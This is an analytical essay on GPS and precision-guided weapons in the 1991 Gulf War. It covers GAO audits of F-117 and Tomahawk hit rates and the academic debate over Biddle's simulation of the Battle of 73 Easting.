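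A portable receiver has a cheap clock instead, and small timing errors matter a great deal. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 kilometres. The remedy is to treat the clock error as a fourth unknown. If the receiver is at (x, y, z) and its clock is fast by b seconds, then the distance it calculates to satellite number i, at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), is

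dᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b

where c is the speed of light. Four satellites give four such equations, which is enough to find x, y, z and b.

The same method is easier to follow on a straight road with a transmitter at each end, 60 kilometres apart. A driver is 20 kilometres from the first transmitter and 40 from the second, but his receiver's clock is fast by 10 millionths of a second. This makes each distance it calculates 3 kilometres too long, giving 23 and 43. If he had only the first transmitter, he would think he was 3 kilometres farther along the road than he was. The second transmitter reveals the error, because the two distances add up to 66 kilometres, 6 more than the length of the road. The clock error adds the same amount to each distance, so the receiver subtracts 3 kilometres from each and sets its clock back by the time a signal takes to travel 3 kilometres.

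This works only because the receiver's clock adds the same error to every distance. An error in one satellite's clock affects only the measured distance to that satellite and does not cancel, so the satellites need atomic clocks. A satellite clock error of ten billionths of a second makes that distance wrong by 3 metres.

### From approval to an incomplete constellation

GPS combined several earlier military projects. The Navy already had Transit, a satellite navigation system dating from 1959. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Sensational Signal*, the Air Force supplied the design of the GPS signal, and the Navy supplied the orbits and its research on atomic clocks. In Inside GNSS's *40th Anniversary of Key DoD Decision on GPS*, Bradford Parkinson, the Air Force colonel who ran the joint programme office, calls the fundamental technologies "pieces that we stole" and sees his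 contribution as putting them together and testing them.

Parkinson's staff spent a weekend at the Pentagon reworking the GPS plan after a setback there that they called Black Thursday. The Pentagon approved the new version in December 1973. The first satellite went up in 1978, and the Air Force launched ten more development satellites by 1985. One was lost in a launch failure in December 1981. Most of the others lasted much longer than the three to five years their designers had planned.

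These satellites were enough to test GPS but too few to provide a continuous service. Each one circles the Earth about twice a day and is below the horizon at any given place for much of that time. The Air Force needed 24 to keep at least four in view everywhere at all times.

Money was one reason this took so long. In 1979 GPS lost 30 per cent of its planned budget for 1981 to 1986. Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998) reports that the Air Force tried to cancel the programme in 1982, complaining of "too many black boxes on the airplane". The Air Force was probably also reluctant to pay for satellites that would help soldiers and sailors as much as its own crews. Parkinson said the Air Force's indifference helped, because it left his team free to build the system.

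The space shuttle Challenger accident caused the next delay. The Air Force had planned to launch the first operational satellite from a shuttle in January 1987, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the Air Force decided to use expendable rockets instead. The satellite did not reach orbit until February 1989, two years late.

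By the start of the war the Air Force had 16 working GPS satellites, according to *Scientific American*. (The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* counts 15.) Ten had been launched in the previous two years, and the other six were old development models that the Air Force had put back into use. If Iraq had invaded Kuwait in the summer of 1988, the Army would have had only the old satellites.

With two-thirds of its satellites in orbit, GPS worked over the Gulf for about three-quarters of the day. The National Research Council puts three-dimensional coverage at 18 hours a day, and Scientific American at about 19. On one day of heavy bombing in February, coverage lasted about 20 hours and the error averaged 7.5 metres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Chart Page*. That was better than the 16 metres the Air Force was promising for the finished system. *GPS Performance* (1992) describes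 how Air Force Space Command had changed the way it ran the satellites to improve service over the Gulf.

When only three GPS satellites were in view, troops could still find their latitude and longitude if they entered their altitude by hand. This was easier in a flat desert than it would have been in mountains or in an aircraft.

### Finding enough receivers

The satellites broadcast two signals, a precise one for the armed forces and a simpler one that anyone could use. The Army had only 550 Manpacks, the backpack-sized military receivers. According to Air Force Reserve Command, in 1989 the Air Force ordered more than 1,000 smaller commercial receivers, which soldiers called "sluggers" after the initials of Small Lightweight GPS Receiver. Each weighed about four pounds, and soldiers could carry it by hand or mount it on a vehicle.

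This was far too few for an army that had to cross a desert. In the five and a half months between the invasion and the war, the Pentagon bought thousands more from companies that sold to civilians. U.S. forces used more than 9,000 commercial receivers in the war, from makers such as Trimble and Magellan, according to Nextgov. About 1,000 were Magellan sets that ran on AA batteries, according to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*. Some soldiers asked their parents to send them receivers.

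Commercial receivers could use only the civilian GPS signal, which the Pentagon deliberately made less accurate, through a feature called Selective Availability, so that enemies could not exploit it. Because so few military receivers were available, the Pentagon set the added error to zero for the war. Iraqi troops with a commercial receiver could have had the same benefit, but the Pentagon evidently judged that its own forces would gain far more.

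The purchase was possible because civilian demand had already led companies to design small GPS receivers and build them in quantity. Ground-surveillance radar had no such market, so the Air Force could not buy a third JSTARS aircraft at any price in those five months. The delay before the fighting still mattered for both systems, because in August 1990 there were no trained JSTARS operators to send and most Army vehicles that later used GPS had no receiver. The U.S. Air Force survey stresses how much the coalition benefited from having this time to learn what its space systems could do. The Pentagon warned in its 1992 report that it could not count on such a long delay in a future war.

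### Navigation in 1991, guided bombs later

The Pentagon's report, as quoted by PBS, concluded that land navigation had benefited most from GPS. Tank crews used it to cross the desert, including during sandstorms, and drivers of meal trucks used it to find front-line units scattered among the dunes. Some F-16s already had receivers, and GPS also helped crews direct air strikes and guide attack helicopters.

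A GPS receiver in an aircraft could make unguided bombing more accurate by showing the crew more exactly where they were when they released a bomb. GPS did not steer the precision bombs of 1991, which homed on a laser spot or a television or infrared picture. The main weapon that did use GPS to correct its course was a cruise missile. B-52 bombers launched only 35 of these, all on the first night of the war.

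A satellite-guided bomb needs its own GPS receiver. Before release, the crew gives it the target's coordinates, and the aircraft passes on its own position. As the bomb falls, instruments inside it track its movements, GPS corrects the instruments' errors, and the fins steer it to the coordinates. Nobody has to see the target or hold a laser on it, so the bomb works through cloud and smoke, and one aircraft can attack several targets in a single pass. But the bomb will miss if the coordinates are wrong or the target has moved.

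After bad weather repeatedly hampered laser guidance in the Gulf War, the Air Force and the Navy developed a GPS-guided bomb, the Joint Direct Attack Munition. Like the laser kits of the 1960s, it fits onto an ordinary bomb, in this case as a new tail. Crews first used it in combat over Yugoslavia in 1999, more than 25 years after the Pentagon approved GPS and four years after the 24-satellite system became fully operational in April 1995.

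The Army was also adding GPS to a longer-range version of ATACMS, which was in full production by 2000. Some critics warned against relying too heavily on GPS, because its signals are very weak when they reach the ground and an enemy can jam them. JASSM, a cruise missile that entered production in 2002, had a special antenna to resist jamming. Iraq had not interfered with American space systems in 1991, so the war had not tested this weakness.

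## What precision forces did in Desert Storm

The air campaign began before dawn on 17 January 1991 and lasted 43 days. The main ground offensive filled only the last 100 hours. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994) describes a four-phase plan. The coalition would first attack Iraq's leadership, air force and long-range missiles, then the air defences around Kuwait, then the Iraqi army there, and finally support the coalition's ground offensive. By January it had enough aircraft to start the first three phases at once. Its crews flew about 40,000 sorties against ground targets and another 50,000 in support, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). Iraq shot down or damaged about six aircraft a day in the first five days. Commanders then kept most crews away from low altitude, and Iraq's radar-guided missiles soon became much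 less dangerous, so the average fell to 1.5 a day. Flying higher saved aircraft, but it made unguided bombs less accurate and put more cloud and haze between the crews and their targets.

### How many of the weapons were guided

GAO gives two figures for the share of air-delivered munitions that were guided. It is 5 per cent based on GAO's ratio of 1 guided munition to 19 unguided, and 8 per cent based on its statement elsewhere that 92 per cent were unguided. Both figures seem to count weapons rather than weight. GAO does not explain the difference, but the lower figure may cover only bombs, and the higher one may also include missiles.

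Either way, the share depends on which munitions are counted. The munitions tables in the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume V* (1993) cover the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. They leave out gun ammunition, rockets and the 2,876 laser-guided Hellfire missiles that Army helicopters fired, which outnumbered the bombs the F-117s dropped.

Guided weapons made up a larger share of the tonnage dropped on strategic targets, such as headquarters, bridges and airfields. That share was 15 to 20 per cent, calculated from GAO's averages for these targets. Most of the unguided bombs, about 39,000 tons, fell on the Iraqi army in the field. B-52 bombers and F-16 fighters dropped about four-fifths of that tonnage.

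The stockpiles from before the crisis were similarly unbalanced. The Air Force's list of munitions stored in and near the region includes about 65,000 unguided bombs and 2,000 laser-guided ones. The survey attributes the shortage of newer guided weapons there to limited funding.

### Stealth and laser guidance on the first night

The F-117 flew 2 per cent of the combat sorties but attacked more than 40 per cent of the strategic targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996). The first figure depends on which flights count as combat. The F-117's nearly 1,300 sorties were 1.4 per cent of all coalition flights and about 3 per cent of those against ground targets. The second figure includes many targets that other aircraft also attacked. The planners also had few alternatives, since F-117s made up about a third of the American aircraft that could drop laser-guided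 bombs able to penetrate hardened targets.

Iraq's air-defence network was the kind of target the F-117 was built for. On the first night, four F-117s, with four bombs for three aimpoints, attacked one part of it. GAO lists that part without a name because the Pentagon deleted the description.

An F-117 pilot finds the target on an infrared display and keeps the laser on it until the bomb lands, usually almost directly beneath the aircraft. The crew of an ordinary aircraft might have to turn away from a missile before the bomb lands, but the F-117 pilot can fly straight on because the defenders probably cannot aim at him. The Air Force therefore argued that stealth made laser-guided bombs more accurate as well as protecting the pilot. The F-117 wing recorded four hits on this target, although GAO found the evidence for two of them missing or contradictory.

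The rest of the night's attacks on the network went less well. The plan called for 17 F-117s to drop 27 bombs on 15 air-defence targets. The pilots did not release five of the bombs, and another five missed. The wing recorded the other 17 as hits, but GAO found problems with the evidence for seven of them. Six of the 15 targets were not hit, including the air defence operations centre in Baghdad. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed 11 of the 15. It judged that eight needed further attack and two did not, and it found the evidence on the other inconclusive.

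Lockheed later claimed that the F-117s had "collapsed Saddam Hussein's air defense system" that night. But at the time, Air Force intelligence called the network "crippled but information is still being passed" on the third day and "down but not out" on the fifth. GAO counted 167 other aircraft that attacked air-defence targets on the first night, so nobody can say how much of the damage the F-117s did.

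Iraq never hit an F-117, but this is weaker evidence for stealth than it looks. Across the aircraft GAO studied, Iraq shot down or damaged 1.7 for every 1,000 strikes. At that rate, about two aircraft would be hit in 1,300 sorties without stealth, and there would be roughly a one-in-nine chance of no hits. The F-117 also flew only at night, when the defenders' guns and heat-seeking missiles were less effective. The coalition lost no F-16s or F-111Fs at night either, and each type flew at least as many night strikes as the F-117.

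The planners' choices are better evidence. On the third day, 72 F-16s flew to Baghdad in daylight, 16 of them to attack a refinery and two headquarters in the city, and Iraq shot down two of the 72. After that, the only crewed aircraft the planners sent to the city centre were F-117s. Air Force generals were wrong when they told Congress that only F-117s had attacked central Baghdad.

GAO also tested the argument that stealth improves accuracy by comparing the F-117 with the F-111F on 49 targets that both attacked, but the comparison does not settle the question. The F-111F hit its target in 85 per cent of strikes and the F-117 in 80 per cent. However, the F-111F's records count a strike as a hit if any of its bombs struck the target, and it dropped an average of 2.1 bombs per strike, compared with 1.1 for the F-117. If every bomb has the same independent chance of hitting, that chance works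 out at about 59 per cent for the F-111F and 76 per cent for the F-117. But on the 22 targets where both used the same kinds of bomb, the same calculation puts the F-111F slightly ahead, at 74 per cent to 70. The two aircraft may also have faced different defences on different days.

### Bombing tanks at night

Before the ground offensive, the coalition wanted to halve the fighting strength of the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait, measured in tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery. On the first day, 80 B-52s bombed the Republican Guard, Iraq's best divisions, and A-10 attack aircraft flew almost 300 sorties against troops along the border. But an unguided bomb dropped from medium altitude rarely hits a tank. F-16 pilots told GAO they thought their bombs were ineffective against tanks.

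In early February, F-111F crews began to hunt tanks at night with their Pave Tack pods. A tank dug into the sand is hard to see by day, but metal warms and cools at a different rate from sand, so the tank stands out in an infrared picture. An F-111F usually carried four laser-guided bombs, and its crew could aim each one at a different tank. Crews called this "tank plinking", and F-15Es and A-6Es later joined in. The tactic contradicted the pre-war view that laser-guided bombs were unsuitable against tanks. Frostic notes that new methods like this one entered the daily attack orders less than a week after someone thought of them.

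He calls Desert Storm the first war with successful large-scale air operations at night. The U.S. Air Force lists the hour of 38,353 strikes, about 41 per cent of which fell between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. local time. The number dropped at dusk and dawn, when most objects are at about the same temperature as the ground and infrared cameras have trouble telling them apart.

The coalition divided the area into squares 30 nautical miles across, called kill boxes. By day, pairs of F-16s known as Killer Scouts patrolled these squares, looked for units that were still active, and directed other aircraft to them.

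Estimates of how many tanks these attacks destroyed vary widely. After the war, the CIA used aerial photographs to study 12 Iraqi divisions with 2,665 tanks and estimated that aircraft had destroyed 1,135 of the tanks, or 43 per cent, before the ground offensive. Regular army divisions lost about 48 per cent of their tanks, while the three Republican Guard divisions in the sample lost only 21 per cent on average, though planners had most wanted to weaken them.

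Even the CIA's figures are probably too high, because its analysts counted any tank that had not moved as destroyed, including some that had broken down or been abandoned. Specialists from the Army's Foreign Science and Technology Center examined 163 tanks left behind in the area. The Iraqis had abandoned 78 of them intact or blown them up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which only 28 came from aircraft. The specialists examined only the tanks they could find, so these may not be typical. GAO concluded from the two studies that the air campaign destroyed or disabled less than half of Iraq's armour in the area.

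Conditions also favoured the coalition's crews. Iraqi units mostly stayed where they were for 38 days, often with their tanks in recognisable formations.

### How the auditors reached their F-117 figures

The Pentagon told Congress in 1992 that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and that 1,634, or 80 per cent, had hit. GAO went back to the F-117 wing's own database, which recorded 1,677 hits, and checked the evidence for each one. It discounted 535 of them, almost a third. The largest group, 360 hits, had recorded miss distances of up to 540 feet. Among the others, some had no video or had video that did not show the bomb landing, and in some cases the wing's analysts had noted that the bomb was a dud or had hit the wrong bunker.

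The wing had relaxed its scoring standards for the war. In peacetime training it called a miss of more than three feet a gross error, and it scored any bomb without video as a miss. During the war it counted a hit whenever a bomb had probably harmed the enemy. Yet the Air Force said in its white paper on the war that a bomb that hit the right building but the wrong spot counted as a miss.

Without the 535 doubtful hits, 1,142 remain, or about 56 per cent of the bombs dropped. GAO rounded this down and put the true hit rate between 55 and 80 per cent.

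It then asked how often a planned attack got as far as dropping a bomb. Of the 2,271 strikes assigned to F-117s, the pilots dropped bombs on 1,702, or 75 per cent. Weather prevented 412 of the others, and most of the rest failed because of trouble in the air. The chance that a planned strike would hit is therefore

- at worst, 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41
- at best, 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

This is the source of the much-quoted range of 41 to 60 per cent. In its covering letter, GAO calls this range the "bomb hit rate" and compares it with the Pentagon's 80 per cent, but the Pentagon's figure covers only bombs that pilots dropped. The comparable figure from the audit is 55 to 80 per cent. The lower range matters to a planner deciding how many aircraft to send.

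The bottom of GAO's range is also too low. To get it, GAO counted all 360 hits with a recorded miss distance as misses, although half of those bombs landed within about five metres of the aimpoint, close enough for a 2,000-pound bomb to destroy many targets. Counting that half as hits raises the bottom of the range from about 56 to about 64 per cent.

The Pentagon largely accepted the finding, replying that GAO's figure "corrects exaggerated information" in the Pentagon's own report to Congress. It added that even two hits in five were a huge improvement on unguided bombing.

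### What 11 tons of guided bombs per target means

GAO also reported that the coalition dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. The auditors calculated these averages by combining the Air Force survey's database of missions, which covers 862 strategic targets, with DIA's wartime damage reports. They could match 357 targets, and counted a target as a full success if DIA judged in its last report on it that it needed no further attack. 190 targets met that test. The other 167 had received an average of 9 tons of guided and 54 tons of unguided munitions.

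A "target" here can be anything from one bunker to an airfield with dozens of shelters, so the averages hide very large differences. The success rates below come from all 432 targets with damage reports, and the tonnages come from the smaller matched group.

| Type of target | Full successes | Guided tons per success | Unguided tons per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known nuclear, biological and chemical sites | 76% | 19.3 | 41.1 |
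| Surface-to-air missile sites | 69% | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Bridges and other supply routes | 67% | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Airfields | 65% | 43.9 | 152.6 |
| Command and communications | 57% | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Electricity | 57% | 5.4 | 49.8 |
| Government centres | 52% | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Oil | 38% | 2.3 | 110.8 |
| Military industry | 31% | 5.2 | 120.2 |
| Scud missile sites | 25% | 7.1 | 94.2 |

For this reason the tonnage is poor evidence against Texas Instruments' advertising slogan for its laser-guided bombs, "one target, one bomb". GAO tested the slogan better by looking at 20 targets, mostly bunkers, shelters and bridges, that each had a single aimpoint. Crews had attacked all of them with Paveway III, the most advanced laser-guided bomb of the war, dropping at least two bombs on each target and four on average.

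Only some of the extra bombs made up for misses. The Pentagon pointed out that a hardened shelter often needs more than one bomb even after a direct hit. Planners also ordered extra bombs because they could not tell whether the first had worked.

Air & Space Forces Magazine attacked the audit in September 1996, after GAO had published a short unclassified summary. The magazine was not neutral, since it belongs to an association that supports the Air Force. It put the average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, compared with 176 bombs per target in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. Even four bombs per target would be far fewer than in either earlier war.

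Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, made the more serious objection that when several kinds of aircraft had attacked a target between two damage reports, GAO gave them all equal credit. An F-117 that attacked a target with its defences intact counted the same as an F-16 that bombed the ruins later. The objection matters because GAO found similar results for the two aircraft, with about 1.4 full successes for every lesser result among the F-117's targets and 1.5 among the F-16's. GAO concluded that an aircraft's cost had no apparent link with its performance. These ratios cannot support that conclusion, because planners gave the most difficult targets to the aircraft they trusted most. GAO also conceded that for most targets nobody could tell which aircraft or bomb had done the damage.

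The same gap in the records undermines some claims on the other side. The Air Force often cited the attacks on the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where 56 F-16s with unguided bombs achieved very little in daylight on the third day. General Buster Glosson told Congress that F-117s destroyed three of the site's four reactors a few nights later. But planners then sent 48 more F-117s over seven nights, which dropped another 66 bombs on the site. Near the end of the war, DIA still recommended further attacks if the aim was to shut the site down completely.

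### Tomahawk

The Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile could attack Baghdad by day without risking a pilot. Ships and submarines launched 288 of them, and 282 began their cruise towards the target. The Pentagon reported a launch success rate of 98 per cent, which does not measure how many hit. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 per cent had hit.

A later study by DIA and the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre that works for the Navy, was much less favourable. It found that about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit their targets. The Pentagon deleted the exact rates from the public version of the audit, but if the two numbers were equal, at most about half of the missiles hit. The study counted a missile as a hit even if it landed in the dirt and did only slight damage to its target.

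Tomahawk navigated by comparing the ground below it with a stored map, and flat desert offered few features to compare. Its warhead was also too weak for the most heavily fortified targets. Two Tomahawks struck the air defence operations centre in Baghdad, which the F-117s had failed to hit on the first night, and left only small craters in its 11-foot-thick concrete roof.

The Navy launched more than 60 per cent of its Tomahawks in the first two days. On 1 February it fired six at an airfield at about 11 in the morning, and only two reached it. General Schwarzkopf approved no more launches after that. The Air Force survey suggests two possible reasons: television coverage of daylight strikes on Baghdad had upset Washington, or the missile cost too much for such a small warhead.

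### Cloud, late reports and hidden targets

The F-117 failed to drop its bombs on a quarter of its planned strikes, mostly because of the weather, while the Air Force as a whole cancelled or broke off about 8 per cent of its sorties. Cloud disrupted other attacks in the first week.

The weather was worse than usual for Iraq but probably better than an air force should expect in most places. According to GAO, there is cloud at or below 3,000 feet on average 9 per cent of the time over Baghdad and 64 per cent of the time over St Petersburg. In the European war the Pentagon had planned for, crews with laser-guided bombs would have had to wait much more often.

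The coalition also struggled to find out what its bombs had done. DIA produced wartime damage reports for only about half of the strategic targets in the Air Force's database. Planners had to prepare attacks two days or more in advance, and when reports came late they sent crews back to targets that were already destroyed. At Tallil airfield, crews hit one bunker with at least seven laser-guided bombs. Video from the aircraft showed that the first four had been enough, but the planners either did not have this information or did not understand it, and ordered two more attacks.

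DIA, the CIA, Schwarzkopf's headquarters and the flying units each kept their own count of destroyed Iraqi army equipment, and the counts did not match well. Analysts credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three they claimed, and gave F-111F crews half credit when there was no usable video. The dispute mattered because the coalition had tied the start of its ground offensive to Iraqi losses.

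Accurate bombs could not help against targets that nobody had found. The 76 per cent success rate against nuclear, biological and chemical sites covers only the 21 known sites for which DIA had damage reports. American intelligence had identified less than 15 per cent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities. After the war, United Nations inspectors visited more than 60 places in their search for chemical weapons alone.

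The worst failure was against the Scud, a ballistic missile that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The coalition bombed fixed launch sites and storage bunkers and kept attack aircraft over the western and eastern launch areas day and night. Other crews searched for launchers and support equipment. This diverted aircraft from attacks on the Iraqi army, and those attacks slowed towards the end of the first week.

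Iraq still launched 88 Scuds. American intelligence had underestimated the number of launchers, and Iraqi crews had surveyed their firing positions before the war, so they could move to one and fire with some confidence. Cloud also made the hunt for launchers harder. One missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97. The U.S. Air Force concluded that the launchers were "never fully suppressed" and that the hunt's effect on the number of launches was difficult to determine. The hunt may have forced Iraqi crews to fire less often, but the coalition could not show that it had destroyed the launchers.

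### How much of the 1970s plan was in place

Perry wanted American forces to be able to see every important target, hit it and destroy it. By 1991 they had made great progress in hitting and destroying targets, at least in clear weather and with the minority of aircraft that carried lasers. They could see large buildings, bridges and stationary tanks, but they were still poor at finding moving or hidden targets and at checking afterwards what they had destroyed.

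The plan had been meant to stop moving columns. The coalition had JSTARS to direct aircraft against them at night, but it had no missile that carried homing weapons. Most of the Iraqi tanks it destroyed were hit one at a time by aircraft that could circle overhead because Iraq's air defences were no longer much of a threat. The CIA's figure, which is probably too high, works out at about 30 tanks a day from 12 divisions that barely moved for more than five weeks. NATO had expected to face far more armour in Germany, moving under thicker cloud and protected by stronger air defences, and might have had only days to stop it.

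## How much of the victory technology explains

Of the coalition's 795,000 troops, 240 died, or fewer than one in 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) puts that loss rate at less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 Six-Day War, which was itself a one-sided victory. Of the 240 dead, 148 were American, and 28 of those died when a Scud missile hit their barracks at Dhahran.

Most forecasters had expected the coalition to win, but with far more casualties than it suffered. The best published casualty forecast was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. The low casualties therefore need more explaining than the victory itself.

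### The case for air power

Aircraft may have beaten the Iraqi army before the ground offensive began. Lewis, in *The Persian Gulf War*, writes that "air power won the Gulf War", though he counts supply helicopters as well as stealth aircraft as air power. The Mitchell Institute's *Desert Storm* (2017) stresses that ground forces fought only in the last four of the war's 43 days, which leaves out the fighting at Khafji in January. The institute belongs to the same Air Force association as Air & Space Forces Magazine.

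Supporters of this view argue that bombing cut Iraqi units off from orders and supplies, destroyed much of their equipment and persuaded many soldiers to desert. There is good evidence for part of this. The conscripts along the border surrendered in large numbers with little resistance. By the Air Force survey's count, the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait had lost about 48 per cent of its tanks, 30 per cent of its armoured troop carriers and almost 60 per cent of its artillery.

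But about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived, and the Republican Guard still had more than three-quarters of its tanks.

The survivors could also still move. According to Biddle, after the ground offensive began, about five divisions with at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles drove into new positions to block the main American advance. Another force of several brigades reached the Burqan oil field in Kuwait and attacked the US Marines there, without losing much to aircraft on the way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Measure of Airpower* (1998) contradicts this account, saying that Iraqi tanks left their positions only twice, at Khafji and in the final retreat, and that aircraft destroyed them both times.

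In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At the same rate, the 1,200 vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles. In fact, all the Iraqi forces together destroyed about 40. Bombing had reduced the Iraqi army, but that does not explain why the surviving vehicles did so little damage.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February, the third day of the ground offensive, the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of heavier divisions in a sandstorm. Near a map line called 73 Easting, three of its troops (units of 20 to 30 armoured vehicles) met a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna Division. Captain H.R. McMaster's troop had nine M1 tanks and 12 Bradleys, which are much more lightly armoured. It attacked at once and hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the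 battle the three troops had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

The Iraqis did fight. American crews heard bullets rattling off their vehicles, and some Iraqi infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. The Iraqis counterattacked after dark. Few surrendered while their equipment still worked.

But the Guard made basic mistakes. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, whereas the Guard had piled loose sand around its own. The heaps were the only landmarks on a flat plain, so they showed the Americans where to aim. They also didn't stop tank rounds, which American crews saw pass through a heap, through the vehicle behind it and out into the desert. The Iraqi observation posts sent no warning either, although a one-word radio message would have been enough.

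After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay away from their vehicles, because aircraft attacked vehicles first. Counts of destroyed tanks leave out this contribution from air power. When the first American tank rounds landed, many crews mistook them for another air raid and ran to their shelters. In one troop's sector, 18 minutes passed before anyone saw the Iraqis fire back. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its own front were empty, though some of those crews had deserted.

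The Americans had a large technical advantage on the ground too. The M1's thermal (infrared) sight let gunners aim through the sandstorm while Iraqi gunners saw almost nothing. But the Marines attacked mostly with 1960s-era M60A1 tanks, few of which had thermal sights. They lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though some of the Iraqi divisions they met fought back.

Clever manoeuvre does not explain the result at 73 Easting either. The Los Angeles Times (1991) credited the victory to the "turning movement" in which two corps moved west of Kuwait to get around the Iraqi defences. That move did collapse the Iraqi border line, but at 73 Easting the Americans drove straight at defenders who faced them and expected an attack from that direction.

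### Refighting the battle on a computer

Biddle argues that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. Better weapons made the consequences of each Iraqi mistake far worse, and the mistakes let those weapons work almost as well as they did on a test range.

He could test this because the Army, DARPA and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had reconstructed 73 Easting in unusual detail. They surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants and recorded what each vehicle did minute by minute. Analysts then reran the battle in Janus, an Army computer simulation, changing a few conditions at a time.

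| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American formation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | Concentrated, as in the real battle | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions only | Concentrated | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning only | Concentrated | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
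| Air supremacy only | Poor positions and no warning | Concentrated | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | Concentrated | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | Concentrated | 40 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | Strung out | More than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi mistakes together raised American losses to almost 50 vehicles, more than 70 per cent of the force, and cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. Giving the Iraqis warning alone added almost nothing to American losses, and improving their positions alone added three vehicles. If these effects had simply added up, the Americans would have lost about five vehicles.

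This is because either mistake was enough to lose the battle. A gunner with a thermal sight can destroy a tank behind a sand heap from 2,000 metres away, whether or not its crew is ready. Even in a good position, a tank cannot fight back without its crew. But a tank in a deep hole with an alert crew stays hidden, even from a thermal sight. The crew drives up to a firing position only when it sees the Americans, who are by then close enough to hit.

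Superior equipment therefore did not guarantee a victory with few losses, and neither did Iraqi mistakes. In the simulation, the Americans lost 40 vehicles without thermal sights or air supremacy, even though the Iraqis made both mistakes. American skill also mattered. When the analysts let the regiment straggle into battle as a poorly trained unit might, its losses rose more than tenfold.

The argument relies heavily on the run with almost 50 losses, and that run has some weaknesses. Janus gives every crew American standards of gunnery unless users change them, so this run pits the regiment against something like an American unit with Iraqi equipment. The Iraqi army could not have reached that standard by digging better positions. When the Army's own analysts tested better Iraqi positions, assuming that the tanks' turrets always stayed above ground, their results looked more like the runs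 in which the Iraqis corrected only one mistake.

The American vehicles also followed their historical routes in every run of the simulation. McMaster said his plan would have been the same under the altered conditions, but a real regiment that was losing heavily could have stopped and called for artillery. The simulation is decent evidence that skill and technology strengthened each other, but the exact simulated losses are less reliable.

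### The critics and Biddle's reply

Four analysts challenged Biddle in 1997, and he answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997). Two of the four, Thomas Keaney and Barry Watts, had written part of the Air Force survey he took his figures on Iraqi losses from.

Keaney objected that Biddle had built a theory of war on one short battle, as did Watts and his co-author Thomas Mahnken. Biddle replied that the simulation fills about eight of his article's 40 pages, and that other battles against the Guard went the same way. At Medina Ridge, for example, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without taking any casualties. This answers the objection that 73 Easting was a fluke. But Biddle reports simulations of only that battle, so his claim about what a skilled defence would have done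 elsewhere has less support.

The same critics blamed the bombing for much of the Iraqis' incompetence. Biddle pointed out that the Iraqi army had been hardly better in its war with Iran, when it faced no serious threat from the air. Bombing could disrupt communications and keep crews in shelters, but it is hard to see how it could have caused engineers to dig tank positions badly.

Mahnken and Watts proposed instead that the coalition won because it better understood what was happening on the battlefield, which they called "situation awareness". Biddle was sympathetic but found the idea too vague to test. In Mahnken and Watts's own examples, the battles of Khafji and Burqan, the Iraqis surprised the coalition but still lost.

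The fourth critic, the political scientist Daryl Press, argued that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. To show that skill was enough, he cited Burqan, where Marines with modest equipment repelled the Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that repelling a clumsy attack is easier than attacking prepared defences, as coalition troops did in most of the ground war.

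Press cited the battle of Wadi al-Batin as evidence that technology was enough. Iraqi tanks fired at M1s there from close range and, he argued, could not penetrate their armour. Biddle calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only four to 11 hits in total, yet those hits destroyed four M1s by striking the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. Better gunners would presumably have destroyed more.

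Press and Biddle disagree partly because they asked different questions. Press wanted to explain why the victory was lopsided, while Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's casualties were uniquely low. Biddle accepts that a gap in skill gave Israel a lopsided victory in 1967 without the weapons of 1991. If so, the coalition could probably have won without its newest technology, but with many more casualties.

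### Press's case against air power

*The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (Press, 2001) uses evidence from the four days of ground fighting to argue that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for Iraq's defeat. Press gives more credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

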